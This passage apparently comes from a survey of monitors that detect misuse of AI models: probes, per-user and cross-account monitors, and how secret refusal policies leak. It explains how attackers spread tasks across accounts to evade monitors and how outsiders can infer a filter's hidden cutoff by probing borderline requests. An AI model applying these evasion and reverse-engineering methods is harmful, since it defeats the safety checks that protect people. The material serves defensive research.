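A probe can also retain information from earlier in a conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 parameters for a model with 501 billion. Set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their tests, while a full language model reading the text caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6%,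 although it needed an extra processor. On replayed old attacks, it cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but those attacks were not designed to evade it, so new ones might succeed more often.

Monitoring the whole conversation helps most when a harmful goal is spread over several requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on artificial conversations between users and AI agents. When each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, one that was given a single message at a time caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that was given everything so far caught 96%.

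The monitors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed its goal. The monitor that caught 96% did this only 17% of the time, and the best monitor did it about half the time. Most badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a public service.

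Pramod and colleagues found that most of the models they tested as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. They count these flags as false alarms because nothing harmful happened. A provider that wants to find people with bad intentions might disagree, but it would need to treat these flags differently from flags for actual harm.

### One history for each user

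A user can also start a new conversation for every request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who used AI models for help getting remote jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter or a practice interview is ordinary, and only someone who sees the whole series of requests can recognize the fraud.

Their monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from any conversation, and has a language model judge them together. When Llama 3 70B judged prompts one at a time, it ranked a harmful one above a harmless one 71% of the time. With the stored prompts, it ranked harmful users above harmless ones 86% of the time. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. The method needs little storage or computation, since it keeps a few prompts and makes one extra call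 to a model. But false alarms rose sharply when only a small share of a user's prompts were harmful.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what a user has obtained instead of what the user seems to want. An expert first lists the parts of each kind of attack. For a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, these might include a fake login page and an email template. After each conversation, a language model marks which parts the user now has. The software never removes a mark and flags the user once the list for any attack is complete enough.

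Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks in a set of 336 test cases, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but roughly half of the test cases were attacks. These figures imply that Magnet wrongly flagged around 3.6% of harmless users. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, it would produce about 48 false alarms for every attacker it caught. Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and it assumes that each attacker has one account.

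### Attacks spread across accounts

An attacker can keep each account's history nearly empty by spreading the work across several accounts. Anthropic reported that in 2025 attackers used its coding agent against about 30 targets by dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much this weakens ordinary monitors. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught attacks spread over several accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They then built a monitor that works across accounts:

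1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for how suspicious it is.
2. The software groups the request with similar ones from all users.
3. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, or one request scores high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to a single attack.

They hid simulated attacks in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic.

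| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One transcript | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times | One transcript | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, and about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than before. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and in real use attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. In a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, even a 1.5% refusal rate means interrupting about 400 of them.

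The monitor can still miss attackers who carefully disguise their tasks. A provider can make new accounts harder to get, for instance by checking identities or payment details, but this doesn't help if the attacker spreads the work over several providers.

### How monitoring differs from auditing

These monitors do the same job as the query auditors of the 1980s, but unlike Audit Expert, they can't calculate everything a user could derive from the answers. Magnet comes closest. Its record, like Audit Expert's, does not grow when a user repeats a question. But each mark in that record is a language model's judgment about a conversation, and the software can't derive any dangerous combinations that the expert left off the list.

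An auditor also had a precise definition of what to protect, and the confidential values were mostly in its own database. Dangerous knowledge is also in books and in other companies' models. Someone who gets nine parts of a plan elsewhere and asks a model for the tenth leaves almost no trace. To be as certain as an auditor, a provider would have to refuse any answer that might be the last missing part, including many answers about basic chemistry.

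The monitor that groups similar requests is a compromise between keeping a separate history for each user and keeping one shared history for all users. Most users never notice it, but someone with an innocent request may be refused because other users have made similar ones.

### Why the refusal rule leaks

A simulatable auditor bases its refusals only on what the user already knows. Its rule can be public because the secret is in the records. This approach doesn't work for safety behavior, where the rule itself must stay secret.

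Refusals reveal nothing about the rule only if the chance that the model refuses a given request is the same under every rule the developer might have chosen. A filter that met this condition would not be applying any rule. When a filter works, the user learns from each decision whether the rule allows that request.

A model's decision to answer or refuse reveals less when it is easier to predict. Everyone expects a model to answer a request for a bread recipe, so that decision reveals nothing. The decision leaks 0.08 bits on average if a user is 99% sure that the model will answer, and one bit if the user thinks the chances are even. Ordinary conversations therefore reveal little about the model's rule for refusing requests, but a user can learn a great deal about it by looking for uncertain cases.

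In the simplest case, a filter gives each request a score from 1 to 1,000 and refuses those above a secret cutoff. There are about 1,000 possible cutoffs, or 10 bits of uncertainty, so ten well-chosen requests are enough to find the right one. Real rules are far more complicated, and nobody outside the company can choose a request's exact score, so finding them takes more requests. Each decision still reveals some information about the rule.

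Differential privacy doesn't help hide a safety filter's policy, because it is designed to hide individual records, not a rule applied to everyone. A filter that met the definition with a small ε would refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing.

Experiments confirm that outsiders can learn a good deal about what a model refuses. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that was tested on Tulu 3, an open model whose refusal training is public, and recovered 83% of the topics in that training. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that an outsider can closely approximate a filter's policy at modest cost. A list of topics is much less informative than the exact rule, however. Someone who knows that a model refuses questions about fraud can't tell from that alone how it will treat a particular question about invoices.

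### What secrecy can still do

A secret that leaks slowly may still be worth keeping if an attacker must spend time and money to learn it. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support this, since jailbreaks and other attacks needed far more questions when the model showed only its final answer.

A provider can also withhold explanations. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied filters for AI agents that carry out tasks such as changing a rent payment. When a filter blocks an action, it sends the agent a message that an attacker may also be able to read. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the filter gave no reason and 39.3% when it followed handwritten guidelines for explaining the block.

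A refusal without an explanation doesn't show an honest agent how to correct its mistake. Man and colleagues trained a filter to explain its refusals in terms of the user's request, without mentioning how it had detected the problem. With these messages, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks. This applies part of the idea behind simulatable auditing. The decision to refuse still reveals something about the rule, but the explanation adds little because it relies on verified or public information.

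A provider can also make some decisions unpredictable. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, analyzed filters that can accept a request, reject it or decline to decide, for example by sending it to a human reviewer. The filter may decline only a fixed share of ordinary requests, and the best way to use that share depends on the attacker:

- Someone who already knows the rule wants to get a borderline request accepted. Declining all borderline requests prevents this.
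- Someone who is trying to learn the rule benefits from that policy, because every "undecided" shows that the line is close. Declining requests at random reveals nothing about where the line is.

In the worst case for the attacker, learning the rule to within 0.1% instead of 1% takes about ten times as many questions if the filter declines at random, but only about 1.5 times as many if it declines borderline cases. In easier cases, such as a rule with a single cutoff, the attacker can find the line quickly under either policy from the accept and reject answers alone. In these cases, the attacker needs only about 43% more questions if the filter declines 30% of requests at random.

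Random refusals have a similar weakness. Suppose a filter refuses one permitted request in ten at random to confuse people who are testing it. Three refusals in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,000 tries, so anyone who repeats a request three times can tell whether the rule forbids it. The attacker has to send at most three times as many requests, while honest users have a tenth of their requests refused. Giving the same answer to every repetition would prevent this, but attackers could get around it by rewording the request, as they can with a database. Randomly allowing forbidden requests would be worse, since some users would get dangerous answers.

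"Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack" suggests changing the guardrail's policy over time, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. This is likely to help only with borderline requests. A large part of the policy has to stay the same, because the guardrail must always refuse the most dangerous requests and allow the plainly harmless ones. Users with borderline requests would also find that the model refuses questions it had answered before.

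Increasing the number of questions an attacker must ask is most useful when someone is monitoring them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect, because attackers reused variations of the same attack on different accounts. An attacker who needs 1,000 questions to learn a rule therefore gives such a monitor much more evidence than one who needs ten.

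They also tested the monitor against attackers who knew how it worked. For two months, six testers could see its design, its scores and how it grouped their requests. The testers found weaknesses that led to improvements, but the monitor still caught 82% of the sessions that used one kind of attack and all 29 that used another. Developers can use tests like this to find out how much protection would remain if the rule became public.
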